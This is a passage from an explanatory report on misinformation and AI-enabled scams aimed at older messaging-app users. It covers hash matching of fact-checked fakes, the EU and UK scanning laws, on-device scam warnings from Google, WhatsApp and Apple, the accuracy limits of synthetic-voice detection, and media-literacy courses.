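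| | Brazil, 2018 | India, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 414 | 4,250 |
| Images posted | 34,109 | About 810,000 |
| Different fact-checked fakes among them | 135 | 205 |
| Posts of those fakes | 2,209 | 2,944 |
| Share of those posts made after the fact-check | 40.7% | 82.2% |
| Most posts of a single fake after its fact-check | 96 | 1,089 |

About 900 posts in Brazil and 2,400 in India could therefore have carried a warning. One picture, which members posted 1,089 times after fact-checkers had debunked it, accounts for much of the Indian figure. Without that picture the share drops to 71.7%, which is probably a better guide to a typical fake.

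These percentages assume that every phone receives the new hash as soon as the fact-check appears. Results from PROTO's tipline during the same Indian election are less favourable, since only 39% of image posts came after the image first reached the tipline. The share after a tip should be higher than the share after a fact-check, because the tip usually comes first. However, the two studies followed different images, and the 205 fakes that fact-checkers chose to write about were probably hoaxes that kept coming back.

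A larger problem is that the list contained few false pictures. Another study found that 10 to 13% of images in Indian public groups before the same election were misinformation. If the same proportion of these 810,000 images were misinformation, the total was between about 80,000 and 105,000. The list recognised only 2,944, or around 3%, and the 82.2% is a share of that small fraction.

A real system would do better than 3%, because WhatsApp could ask fact-checkers for the original pictures. Fact-checkers often publish an altered version of a picture to avoid spreading it, and Reis and colleagues could not match originals they never saw. It is hard to say how much the originals would help, because most false pictures are never fact-checked.

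The sample is also weak evidence about older users, because the groups were public and political and the data include no ages. Roughly 15% of the images related to false health information, which people mostly forward in case it helps someone. A list might therefore be particularly useful in family chats, but nobody has measured how often fact-checked pictures appear there.

### Fakes that are not on the list

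A hash list can match only fakes that somebody has already found, checked and added. A warning on the phone, like a tipline's reply, would therefore usually come too late when a new fake first circulates, and would work better against an old hoax that returns every few months.

AI makes it easier to avoid the list of known fakes. Reposting the same portrait of the heart specialist will set off the warning, but a forger can generate a new portrait, with another pose and background, that has a new hash. Tiplines can group reworded texts by meaning, but a perceptual hash describes only the arrangement of light and dark in an image, so two pictures that make the same false claim may have very different hashes. A clone of a grandson's voice made for one phone call or one chat will never appear on a list.

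Voice notes need a different technique because PDQ works only on pictures. Audio fingerprints, which apps use to recognise songs, could identify a copy of the same recording even after compression. But if the forger has the cloned voice read the script again at a slightly different pace, that makes a new recording. Reis and colleagues mention both video and images in their proposal, but they tested only images.

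For video, the main danger may be false alarms, because many fakes are real footage with a synthetic soundtrack. If a forger replaces only the sound of a television interview with the heart specialist, a list of picture hashes that includes the fake would also flag the original, in which the specialist may be telling patients to keep taking their tablets. Comparing the sound too would fix this case but would still miss the next version of the fake.

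Genuine photographs cause a similar difficulty. Reis and colleagues cite research finding that the most common kind of false image is an old picture shared out of context, such as a photo of a flood ten years ago presented as last week's. Someone else might share the same picture with the correct date. The hash does not include the sender's caption, so the phone cannot tell these uses apart. A careful warning would describe the false claim that has accompanied the picture instead of calling the picture fake.

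### A warning to the owner or a report to someone else

In the basic version of the design, only the person holding the phone learns that a picture has matched, not WhatsApp or the police. Reis and colleagues add that Facebook could "optionally" count matches and collect statistics about users who repeatedly send such content. With that option, the company would learn that a particular person keeps sending a certain kind of political or medical picture in private chats, which is information that encryption is meant to keep from it.

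The best-known case against scanning on the phone is *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson and 13 other researchers in cryptography and computer security. They argue that scanning a message before encryption defeats the purpose of encrypting it, since an outsider who receives the scanner's results does not need to break the encryption. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, summarises their view that such scanning is bulk interception spread across every device. This argument applies fully to software that reports what it finds, but much less to a warning that stays on the phone, because no outsider receives anything.

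Abelson and colleagues also object that the list can grow in secret. A hash is a string of digits from which nobody can recover the picture, so a phone's owner cannot tell whether an entry stands for a child abuse image, a hoax about tablets or a cartoon of the prime minister. A government could press the company to add entries without any visible change to the app. Even warnings that stay on the phone are open to this abuse, particularly if a match also stops people from sending the picture, because the government could then suppress the cartoon without learning who had tried to send it.

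Their third objection concerns errors. Reis and colleagues cite a WhatsApp figure from 2017 of 4.5 billion images a day. If a hashing system wrongly matched one image in a million (an invented rate), it would make 4,500 mistakes a day. If the phone only showed warnings, 4,500 people would see an unnecessary label. If it sent the pictures to reviewers, strangers would look at 4,500 innocent private pictures, presumably including some of people's children, and a careless reviewer might pass some to the police. Attackers can also cause false matches by adjusting a harmless image until its hash matches an entry on the list.

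Reis and colleagues accept that new software on the phone creates more opportunities for security breaches. They present their design as a middle ground between governments that want access to encrypted messages and a company that says encryption makes moderation impossible. That description largely fits the warning-only version, but not the version with statistics on repeat senders.

### Hiding the list and the result

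Supporters of scanning reply that matching need not expose people's pictures. In November 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works against child sexual abuse images, defended matching known images as effective, already used by services and protective of privacy, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*.

Cryptographers have designed ways to compare a picture with a list without either side showing the other what it holds. A simple version uses powers and remainders. Suppose each hash stands for a number, and both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 23.

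1. The listed fake is the number 4, and the company's secret is 5. The company publishes 4 to the power of 5, which leaves a remainder of 12.
2. The phone holds a picture that is also the number 4. It picks its own secret, 3, and sends the company 4 to the power of 3, which leaves 18.
3. The company raises 18 to the power of 5, which leaves 3, and sends that back.
4. The phone removes its own secret by raising 3 to the power of 4, which leaves 12. That is on the published list, so the picture matches.

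The company received only 18, which could have come from any picture because the phone chooses a new secret each time. The phone received only 12, and with the very large numbers real systems use, it could not work out which picture an entry represents. The phone's owner learns the result, but the company does not.

This simple version needs the two hashes to be identical, but perceptual hashing depends on near matches. Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, computer scientists at Princeton University, designed a system that can handle near matches. In August 2021 they wrote in the Washington Post that the technology was dangerous because others could easily repurpose it for surveillance and censorship.

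Apple proposed the most prominent system that same month. As users uploaded photos to Apple's cloud storage, their phones would have compared the photos with a hidden list of child abuse images. The phone would have attached an encrypted record of the result to each photo but could not have read it. Apple could have opened the records only after about 30 photos from one account had matched.

A 30-match threshold protects people well against accidental matches. At a false-match rate of one in a million, someone with 20,000 photos has about a 2% chance of at least one false match, but practically no chance of 30. The threshold does not protect people against a government that adds 30 pictures of a protest to the list. Within weeks, outsiders had extracted Apple's hashing program and produced unrelated images with the same hash. Apple postponed the plan and abandoned it in December 2022.

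Hiding the list makes sense for child abuse images, since offenders could use an open list to test which of their pictures the system would catch. A forger could test his fakes the same way, but he can already read the fact-checks and can easily make a new picture. A list of fact-checked fakes could therefore be public, with each hash linked to the article that explains the fake. Anyone could hash the picture in the article and confirm that the entry is what WhatsApp says it is. This would answer much of the objection about secret additions and make the elaborate cryptography largely unnecessary for misinformation.

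### The European Union's scanning law

The EU has a temporary law that allows companies to scan messages to detect child sexual abuse, and it has been negotiating a permanent one since 2022. Neither allows a company to search private messages for false claims about pills or elections.

EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of electronic messages, and since December 2020 it has covered messaging apps and webmail. A temporary 2021 law made an exception so that companies could keep scanning voluntarily for abuse material. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so, according to Reuter's 2026 article *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* on the German digital-rights site Netzpolitik.

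In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent regulation, which critics call "Chat Control", that would let authorities order a service to detect child sexual abuse material. The draft included client-side scanning of encrypted chats, but the European Parliament and, after years of negotiation, the member states rejected that part, as Rudl reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). Parliament's 2023 position kept mandatory detection, but only on a court's decision and against users already known for such offences, according to Agence Europe's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*.

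The Council, which represents the governments, took longer. *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025) describes how Denmark tried to revive mandatory orders for encrypted services during its 2025 presidency and gave up that autumn. On 26 November 2025 the Council agreed to drop the orders and make voluntary scanning permanent. Its text would also set up an EU Centre to keep a central database of verified indicators, including hashes of known images. Negotiations with Parliament began two weeks after the Council's agreement.

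In March 2026 Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the temporary law, which expired on 3 April. The next day Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning anyway, as Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation* reported. They blamed the EU for the legal uncertainty.

In July the EU adopted a new temporary law that runs until 3 April 2028. Its text, in the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), describes hash matching in almost the same terms as the Reis proposal. A service compares an image or video with hashes of verified material in a child-protection organisation's database. The law differs greatly from the proposal in what happens after a match. The service must report a verified suspicion to the police or a child-protection organisation without delay, and it may block the user's account. It can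 keep the data for up to 12 months. A person must confirm previously unidentified material, and companies must publish their error rates.

The new law does not apply to audio communications or to messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be applied" matter most here, because client-side scanning can take place before the phone encrypts a message. WhatsApp and Signal therefore remain exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

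The permanent law was still unsettled at the start of December 2026. In June, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) drew on leaked papers to describe the main dispute, which is whether services may voluntarily scan all their users or must scan only suspects. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* summarises a German diplomatic cable from November that sets out what each side wants services to look for.

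| Position | Known images | New images | Adults approaching children |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least nine governments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several other governments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some governments | Yes | No | No |
| Parliament | Yes, for specific users and with a judge's approval | No | No |

Detecting known images requires only a hash list, but detecting new images or suspicious conversations requires AI classifiers, which estimate what an unfamiliar file or text contains and make more mistakes. A system against misinformation would also need classifiers if it tried to detect new synthetic voices as well as fact-checked fakes.

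In June the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. Parliament had made this a condition for discussing detection, and France's representative described it as a concession by the governments. On 1 December the French outlet Contexte published a leaked proposal from Ireland, which holds the Council's rotating presidency. According to Reuter, the proposal would remove the explicit protection of encrypted chats from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could open the way to client-side scanning. The wording would not oblige WhatsApp to scan, and a company that opposes scanning would presumably decline, but another service might choose to do it.

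Both camps stepped up their campaigns that week. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* by Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who has campaigned against the law for years. In the other camp, the IWF told the Irish government that children's safety online was at risk unless the two sides agreed "without delay", according to O'Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*.

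Member states' ambassadors discussed the law on 2 December, and the next round of negotiations is due on 8 December. An agreement is far from certain. Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) reports that the previous political round, at the end of September, ended without agreement on private chats. If the talks fail, the temporary law and its exemption for encrypted messages stay in force until April 2028.

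### The British power to order scanning

Britain already has a law that could apply to encrypted chats. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to order a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse content, including in private messages. Ofcom can also order a service to make its best efforts to develop such technology. The power covers terrorist content too, but only where people post it publicly.

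The Act has no exemption for end-to-end encryption. While Parliament was debating the bill, WhatsApp and Signal said they would rather lose their British users than weaken their encryption. In September 2023 the government told the House of Lords that Ofcom would order scanning only where it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom began consulting on those standards in December 2024.

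The EU's temporary law explicitly excludes encrypted chats, so lawmakers would have to vote to remove that protection. In Britain, the protection depends on officials judging that no technology is good enough yet, and they could change their minds without a new law if cryptography or classifiers improve.

The same Act makes it a crime to send a message that the sender knows to be false, if the sender means to cause "non-trivial" psychological or physical harm. The scanning power does not cover this offence. The maker of the heart specialist recording could conceivably be guilty of it, but the nephew and the aunt could not, because they believed the recording.

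### From abuse images to false ones

The argument against scanning for abuse images also applies to scanning for misinformation because the two systems share almost all their parts. Both need a hashing program, a list of hashes and software on the phone that acts on a match. Once hundreds of millions of phones have these parts, anyone who controls the list can use them to search for other pictures. Critics of the European law expect this, and the Reis proposal shows how natural the step can seem. Reis and colleagues defend their design as practical because platforms already use hashes against unlawful content. They note that WhatsApp checks unencrypted profile photos for child abuse images, and they propose extending this method to the user's device and to false stories.

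India's demand that WhatsApp identify the first sender of a message shows how strongly governments can press companies. If every phone held a list of forbidden pictures, such governments could also make demands about what it contains.

Matching known fakes also differs from matching child abuse images, mostly in ways that favour a modest system for misinformation. Possessing an abuse image is a crime in most countries whatever the caption says, whereas a false picture is usually legal, and some people share one to warn others. Reporting a match to the police is at least arguable for abuse images but very hard to justify for false pictures. Without reports, errors do much less harm. But a list of fakes is harder to agree on, because people dispute political fact-checks far more than the contents of an abuse database.

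A defensible version for WhatsApp would keep the list public, limit it to pictures with a published fact-check, show the warning only to the phone's owner, and still let people send the picture. It could also be optional, though older people who rarely change settings might then never get it. Turning it on for everyone would reach them, but it would also put the scanner on every phone. Users would still have to trust that the app does what WhatsApp says, because a routine update could make it report matches without any visible change on the screen.

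## Detecting AI voices and scams on the phone

A classifier is a program that learns from many examples to estimate which category a new file or conversation belongs to. In principle, it can detect a clone of a grandson's voice that a fraudster made for one phone call, which a list of known fakes would miss. Developers can train a classifier to recognise synthetic voices, or to recognise the pattern of a scam regardless of who is speaking. Google, WhatsApp and Apple now all offer scam warnings that run largely on the phone itself, but none of them describes its tool as a detector of synthetic voices.

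### The frauds, and what they cost

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) cites an early case from 2019, in which a fraudster used AI to imitate the chief executive of a British energy company's parent firm and obtained $243,000. Scammers use the same trick on older people by imitating a grandchild and asking for less money. In fake endorsements, a famous doctor or businessman appears to recommend a remedy or an investment, and the victim contacts the scammer.

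Fraudsters may no longer need to speak to their victims themselves. Bhatti and colleagues describe ViKing, a research system that connects a language model and a synthetic voice to a phone line. In controlled experiments, it got a substantial share of participants to give away sensitive information.

It is hard to say how much older people lose to such frauds. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* cites an estimate by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry group, that scammers stole more than $1 trillion from mobile phone users worldwide in 2024. That total covers victims of all ages and scams with and without AI, so it does not show how much older people lose or how much of that loss involves AI. Better police statistics would not fully settle AI's share, because many victims cannot tell whether the voice they heard was a clone and can report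 only what they believed.

### Google's warnings on calls, texts and notifications

Google's Scam Detection analyses phone calls as they happen on newer Pixel phones, using Gemini Nano, a small version of Google's language model that runs on the phone itself. It looks for speech patterns common in fraud, such as a request for payment in gift cards to complete a delivery. If a scam seems likely, the phone shows an alert, makes a sound and vibrates, and the user can hang up or tap "Not a scam". According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the phone does not store the audio or a transcript, or send them anywhere. It also beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes so that the other person knows the feature is on.

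The model responds to what the caller asks for, so a more realistic voice clone should not make it less accurate. But a fake grandson who needs money after an accident says much the same things as a real one. Scam Detection also never runs during calls with the user's contacts, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*. This protects family conversations, but fraudsters can disguise the number they call from. If one displayed the grandson's number, the phone would presumably treat the caller as a contact and not run Scam Detection.

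Google Messages, Google's texting app, runs a similar check on ordinary text messages from people outside the user's contacts. It now also looks for slower frauds, such as fake job offers and false romances that end in an investment. The analysis runs on the phone, but if the user reports a conversation, Google and the phone network receive the sender's details and recent messages. The Stack noted that Google may also briefly process the contents of unencrypted messages to detect spam.

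A third version checks other companies' chat apps by reading their notifications. It marks a suspicious notification with a red icon and a "Likely scam" button that opens an explanation. Google's *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone* states that the warning does not appear while the user is inside the chat app. Google has partly closed that gap in the United States, where its keyboard can show a warning while someone is typing a reply, according to Ubergizmo's *Your Pixel Phone Can Warn You About Likely Chat Scams* (2026). Voice notes remain a problem because their notifications usually show only that a recording has arrived, so the model has no words to analyse.

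### WhatsApp's Scam Alert

WhatsApp finished rolling out its own tool, Scam Alert, on 8 December 2026, according to *Meta debuts WhatsApp scam alerts, powered by machine learning* (Starks, 2026). It works on Android phones and iPhones (WABetaInfo, *WhatsApp announces Scam Alert on Android and iOS*, 2026). Once the user turns it on, the app downloads a model trained on scam conversations that users have reported, and uses it to check messages from people who are not contacts.

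If a message looks like a scam, WhatsApp pauses the chat before the user can type a reply. A warning shows where the sender is messaging from and which groups the two have in common, and lets the user block and report the sender or mark the chat as trusted. The sender cannot see the warning. WhatsApp learns about a particular warning only if the user reports the chat, or marks it as trusted and agrees to share the last five messages received.

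Scam Alert is a form of client-side detection. WhatsApp has long opposed client-side scanning, but Scam Alert differs in that it does not report messages automatically. Meta (2026) also tries to address the objection that a company or government could secretly change what such software looks for. It records every version of the model in a public log kept by another company, and phones will not load a version missing from the log. Outside researchers can download the same model and test it. This is a serious safeguard, but a model is harder to inspect than a public list of fact-checked pictures, because researchers can learn how it behaves only by trying messages on it.

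Meta describes the technique as text classification, so Scam Alert would probably not analyse what a cloned voice says in a voice note. It could still catch typed messages around the recording, such as "Grandma, this is my new number". It would not check the fake heart specialist's recording, because the aunt received it from her nephew, who is in her contacts.

### Apple's check on behaviour

iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's software, introduced a setting called Impersonation Risk Detection, which looks for signs that someone is acting under pressure. According to Tom's Guide's *iOS 27 will help protect you from social engineering scams*, the software analyses behaviour on the device but not the contents of messages, emails or photos. It discards the underlying data and sends Apple a single value, which Apple can combine with signs of unusual activity on the person's account.

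An app that supports iOS 27's scam-detection feature can learn that a scam may be in progress without receiving the data behind the warning (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple's new iOS 27 feature looks for signs you're being scammed*). A payment app could use the warning to delay a transfer. The delay could help however good a cloned voice is, and even when the fraudster called on a landline, provided that the victim pays through a supported app on her iPhone. Apple has not named the supported apps (Zahn, *Apple iOS 27*). The feature does nothing about false medical advice, which leads to no payment.

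| Tool | What it examines | On by default | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, phone calls | Speech in calls with non-contacts | No | Pixel 6 or newer in the US; Pixel 9 or newer in 12 other countries; Galaxy S26 in the US |
| Google Messages | Texts from non-contacts | Yes | Android phones in more than 20 countries |
| Google, chat notifications | Text of new notifications | Yes, on Pixels | Pixel 6 or newer; other makers' phones from late 2026 |
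| WhatsApp Scam Alert | Messages from non-contacts | No | Android phones and iPhones |
| Apple | Behaviour on the device | No | iPhones with iOS 27 |

### Checking messages in sealed hardware

A phone can run only a fairly small model, so the alternative is to send messages to a larger one in a data centre, on hardware designed so that even the company running it cannot see inside. Google is adding this to Google Messages as an optional "Enhanced protection" mode (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*). Its cloud models examine conversations with unknown senders in a system called Private AI Compute. WhatsApp has a comparable system, Private Processing. For Scam Alert, though, Meta uses sealed hardware only to count warnings, and it explains how the hardware is sealed in its description of the counting.

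1. The phone asks the server to identify its software. The server's hardware returns a signed fingerprint of the program it is running.
2. The phone looks for that fingerprint in a public log that an outside company keeps, and sends nothing if it is missing.
3. The phone encrypts its data so that only that program can read it, and sends it through another company's relay, which removes the phone's internet address.
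4. The program combines the data with data from many other phones, deletes the individual entries and adds small random errors to the totals before WhatsApp sees them.

Meta acknowledges that the guarantees of such hardware are not absolute. A breach of Scam Alert's counts would reveal how many warnings a phone had shown, but probably not whose phone it was. A breach of a system that checks the messages themselves could expose private conversations, including the words of people who never chose to use it. Cloud checking therefore carries a greater privacy risk than checking on the phone, but it could in principle bring a more capable model to people with cheap phones.

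### How accurate the scam warnings are

None of the three companies appears to have published how many scams its tool catches or how often it flags genuine messages. Google acknowledges on its help page that Scam Detection is "not 100% accurate". It says Gemini Nano outperformed its other models in testing but gives no scores. Google also paid the security firm Leviathan to compare four phones, and Google's Pixel 9 Pro came first. The comparison covered only features that are on by default, so it presumably left out the call warnings, which are off by default.

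Google also describes a Californian IT worker who had almost believed a caller posing as his bank. The warning made him pause and check his banking app, where he found no fraudulent charge. This is how the tool should work, but Google chose the example, and he was probably better placed than most people to act on the warning.

Meta plans to judge Scam Alert by counting how often people block a sender after a warning and how often they mark the chat as trusted. A victim who already believes the scammer will mark the chat as trusted, so a correct warning will look like a false alarm. The counts also leave out every scam the model missed. Because the model is public, an outside researcher could evaluate it better by testing it on a collection of real scam messages.

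### Why most warnings about fake voices would be wrong

A synthetic-voice detector would have a harder task than a scam warning because nearly all voice notes are genuine. If 1% of voice notes were synthetic, the machine detector from the 2026 listening game, with 94.5% accuracy on both real and fake recordings, would raise about six false alarms for every fake it caught.

If a share *p* of recordings is fake, and a detector flags a share *h* of the fakes and a share *f* of the genuine recordings, then the share of its warnings that are correct is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*). This share depends heavily on *p*, as these examples with the same detector show.

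| Share of 10,000 notes that are synthetic | Fakes flagged | Genuine notes flagged | Warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 549 | 2% |
| 1% | 95 | 545 | 15% |
| 10% | 945 | 495 | 66% |

This is a good reason for Google and WhatsApp to check only messages and calls from strangers, where the proportion of scams must be much higher than in a family chat. But this rule also exempts everything that relatives forward.

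At the 1% rate, an older woman who received 20 voice notes a day would see about one false warning every day and a correct one every five days. She would soon learn to dismiss the warnings. The developer could make the detector more cautious, so that it flagged only half of the fakes but just 0.5% of the genuine notes (invented figures). Half of its warnings would then be correct, but people who received the unflagged fakes might take the lack of a warning as a sign that the recordings were genuine.

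### Compression, new speech systems and older voices

The 94.5% figure is also likely too high for voice notes. Detectors rely partly on faint irregularities that speech software leaves in a recording. Messaging apps compress voice notes by discarding detail that listeners hardly notice, which can remove some of these irregularities. Background noise or music can cover others.

The listening game's detector also did worse on some newer speech systems, which can leave traces that were not in a detector's training data. Many recent systems use a neural codec, a program that turns speech into a short series of codes and rebuilds the sound from them.

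In *Bridging the Age Gap*, Phukan, Girish and colleagues (2026) asked whether detectors do worse on older people's voices, which tend to be breathier, less steady in pitch and less regular in timing. They passed 60,749 real recordings of older speakers through 14 versions of neural codecs, producing about 850,000 synthetic copies with the same words and recognisably the same voices. They then tested two existing detectors using the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to miss the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags among genuine recordings.

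The better of the two detectors had an equal error rate of 12.9% on English speakers aged 18 to 45, 25.8% on English speakers aged 60 and over, and 28.3% on Mandarin speakers aged 75 to 85. If 1% of voice notes were synthetic, about 6% of warnings would be correct at an error rate of 12.9%, and about 3% at 25.8%.

The English test set had only two older speakers, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. The Mandarin collection was much larger and had a similar error rate, but it included no younger speakers for comparison. The finding is still plausible, and it matters in a group chat of retired colleagues, where most of the genuine voices belong to older people. An equal error rate does not show whether a detector with one fixed threshold would wrongly flag more of those voices or miss more clones of them.

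Training on older voices helped a great deal. Phukan and colleagues' best new system had an average equal error rate of 1.7%. At that rate, about 37% of warnings in the same example would be correct. Some of the codecs appeared in both the training and the test recordings, though, so part of the improvement may come from having trained on those codecs.

The researchers made every fake by passing a real person's recorded sentence through a neural codec. Neural codecs were originally a way to compress sound, and a messaging service could adopt one to save data. Genuine voice notes would then contain the kind of traces that such a detector looks for, so it could mistake them for fakes.

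People may also be better than machines at recognising genuine speech. Sun and colleagues cite a comparison across several sets of recordings in which listeners identified real voices more often than several detectors did, and noticed some robotic fakes that the detectors missed. The listening game had the opposite result, so the ranking seems to depend on the recordings and detector used.

### Watermarks and signed metadata

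The company that makes a speech generator can also mark its output, so the recipient's phone can check for the mark instead of estimating whether the voice is AI-generated. A watermark is a pattern the generator adds to the sound that software can detect but listeners do not notice. Signed metadata is information attached to the file about which tool or person made it, with a digital signature that shows whether anyone has changed the file since.

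A recording's signed metadata is unlikely to survive being sent through a messaging app. The signature matches only the original file, and an app that compresses the recording creates a new file. The app could check the original and attach new signed metadata, but both the sender's and the recipient's phones would have to support this. In the invented case, the nephew saved only the audio from a video site, and doing so could have removed the metadata before WhatsApp handled the file.

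A watermark has a better chance of surviving because it is part of the sound. Whether it does depends on its design, the length of the clip and how strongly the app compresses it. Playing a clip aloud and recording it again is a harsher test. Bhatti and colleagues point out that watermarking generally assumes that whoever runs the speech system builds it in. A forger who uses his own computer to run a program without watermarking avoids it.

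Watermarks can produce very few false alarms, which is their main advantage. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of 100 synthetic notes come from services that add a watermark, that the mark survives in 80% of those, and that the software wrongly detects a mark in 1 of every 10,000 genuine notes. Among the same 10,000 notes, the phone would flag 40 fakes and about one genuine recording. It would catch far fewer fakes than the detector's 95, but nearly every warning would be right. People would have to understand that a recording may be fake even if it has no watermark, and that what a watermarked recording says may still be true.

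A phone can check a recording for a watermark without sending the recording anywhere, if the company that makes the watermark publishes its detection software. Signed metadata is riskier for privacy when it names a person. Someone who records police abuse, for example, may not want their name attached to the file when strangers forward it.

A similar idea already works for some phone calls. Under an arrangement between Google and several banks, including Banco do Brasil, Android checks with the bank's app whether the bank is really calling. If it is not, the phone ends the call and tells the user. Even a perfect clone of a bank employee's voice would not help the caller, because the check does not depend on the voice. There is no comparable service for calls from someone claiming to be a grandson or other relative.

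### Older phones, settings and ignored warnings

The most capable tools work only on recent phones. Google's new check on unfamiliar links requires a Pixel 10, Galaxy S26 or similar phone, according to *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features* (Simons, 2026). An older person using her son's old phone will not have it. Simons also reports that warnings on chat notifications are coming to phones from eight other makers, including Xiaomi, OPPO and TECNO, which should reach many more people. People on landlines get none of the call warnings.

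Coverage also varies by country and language. The call warnings work in India on the Pixel 9 and newer phones, but not in Brazil. Google's six listed languages for text messages include Portuguese but not Hindi, and its help page for chat notifications lists only English. WhatsApp's Scam Alert could probably reach the most older people, because it does not require a particular make of phone. But users have to find it in their account settings and turn it on, and about half of the older Indians in the HelpAge survey avoided digital tools for fear of making a mistake. Turning such warnings on for everyone would reach these people. It would reduce privacy only slightly, because message content stays on the phone unless the user sends it, and WhatsApp otherwise receives only anonymous totals of warnings and responses. Some people would still object to software reading their messages without their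 permission.

There is little evidence on whether older people act on the warnings. Bhatti and colleagues cite research in which people often went along with scam calls even after expressing suspicion, so a warning that only raises suspicion may not be enough. They also cite design studies in which older adults said it was important to trust a warning and understand the reason for it, and were concerned about seeing too many. Other research found that people misunderstand what scam detectors on phones do. WhatsApp's pause is more promising than a small icon because the user has to make a choice before replying.

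A scammer who is still talking to the victim can tell her to mark his chat as trusted. Scam Alert then removes the warning and never flags that chat again. Apple's feature can take up to 24 hours to switch off, and Cult of Mac explains that this delay stops a scammer from getting the victim to disable the feature during a call. WhatsApp could also wait a day before it stops checking a chat that a user has marked as trusted.

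## Teaching older users, and correcting claims in family chats

Scam warnings on phones, such as WhatsApp's Scam Alert, check messages from strangers, so they miss what relatives forward. Older people can also learn to check doubtful messages themselves, and relatives can correct a false claim when it appears in the chat. Neither approach needs new software, and researchers have tested both for longer than they have tested scam warnings.

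### An hour-long course for older Americans

MediaWise, a non-profit journalism organisation, offered an online course called MediaWise for Seniors during the 2020 US presidential election. Students worked at their own pace through about an hour of videos, exercises and short quizzes. The presenters included people many of them would know from television, such as Joan Lunden and Christiane Amanpour. Much of the material was about Facebook.

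The course taught lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about a claim instead of judging the page by its looks. Students also learned reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture and so exposes old photos presented as new. Other lessons covered search engines and Wikipedia.

Moore and Hancock (2022), in *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience*, surveyed 143 people before and after they took the course. For comparison, 238 people from Lucid, a company that supplies survey participants, answered the same two surveys without taking the course. Each survey had three true and three false headlines, and the second used new ones. People rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). Moore and Hancock counted a rating as right if it was on the correct side of 4, the midpoint, and left out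 ratings of 4.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Course group: headlines judged correctly | 64% | 85% |
| True headlines only | 52% | 88% |
| False headlines only | 75% | 82% |
| Comparison group: headlines judged correctly | 55% | 57% |
| Course group: headlines people said they had looked up | 4% | 71% |
| Comparison group: headlines people said they had looked up | 3% | 2% |

The course group's odds of judging a headline correctly rose from about 1.8:1 to 5.7:1, while the comparison group's barely changed. Most of the gain came from true headlines, nearly half of which the students had wrongly rejected at the start. They also became slightly better at rejecting false headlines. The course group's averages imply a rise from about 0.7 to 2.1 on the measure of discernment that Ramos and Van Boven used.

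### Volunteers, and headlines that anyone could look up

The students may not have become much better at judging a headline just by reading it. Their overall score would still have risen to 85% if they were right about 94% of the time when they looked a headline up and no better than before when they didn't. The course taught them to look things up, which is a useful habit. But all twelve headlines came from Snopes, an American fact-checking site, so a quick search would usually have found the answer. A search would find nothing about a voice note someone made that morning.

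Moore and Hancock did not assign people to the course at random. The students had volunteered for an hour of lessons on false news, while the comparison group had signed up to answer surveys. The two groups were already nine points apart on the first survey, so the researchers showed the comparison group an advertisement for the course and repeated the analysis with only the 80 people who said they would be interested. The results were similar. This is some reassurance, but expressing interest in a course is much easier than finishing one. The student group also included only the 143 people who finished the course, so it leaves out anyone who gave up because it was too hard.

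Students took the second survey immediately after the course, when they knew what their teachers hoped to see, and the 71% is self-reported. Moore and Hancock did not follow up with them later, so a student who looked up most headlines that day may have stopped within a month.

The average age was 67 in the course group and 64 in the comparison group, but the paper gives no minimum age. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults* lists the participants as 60 and over, while *Psychological Interventions for Mis/Disinformation Detection* (Barnett, Warmelink and colleagues, 2026) lists them as 50 and over.

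Moore, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Can digital literacy improve older adults' resilience to misinformation?*, planned a stronger test of the same course, an experiment with 1,600 people that would include a follow-up survey one week later and records of what participants read online. They do not appear to have published results yet.

Until then, the closest randomised evidence on lateral reading comes from adults of all ages. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a trial with 2,666 Germans. Some learned lateral reading, and others learned to search for the claim itself. Both methods brought small improvements, some too small to distinguish from chance. Two weeks later, discernment had improved in all groups, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the teaching. The effect of MediaWise for Seniors is therefore probably real but much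 smaller than 21 points.

### One hour and four months in Bihar

Two randomised trials in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, suggest that the length of the teaching matters. For *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan (2020) sent trained interviewers to the homes of 1,224 people in the city of Gaya during the 2019 general election. In visits of up to an hour, they showed people how to run a reverse image search and use a fact-checking website, explained why four political stories were false, and left a flyer with six tips. A comparison group heard about plastic pollution instead.

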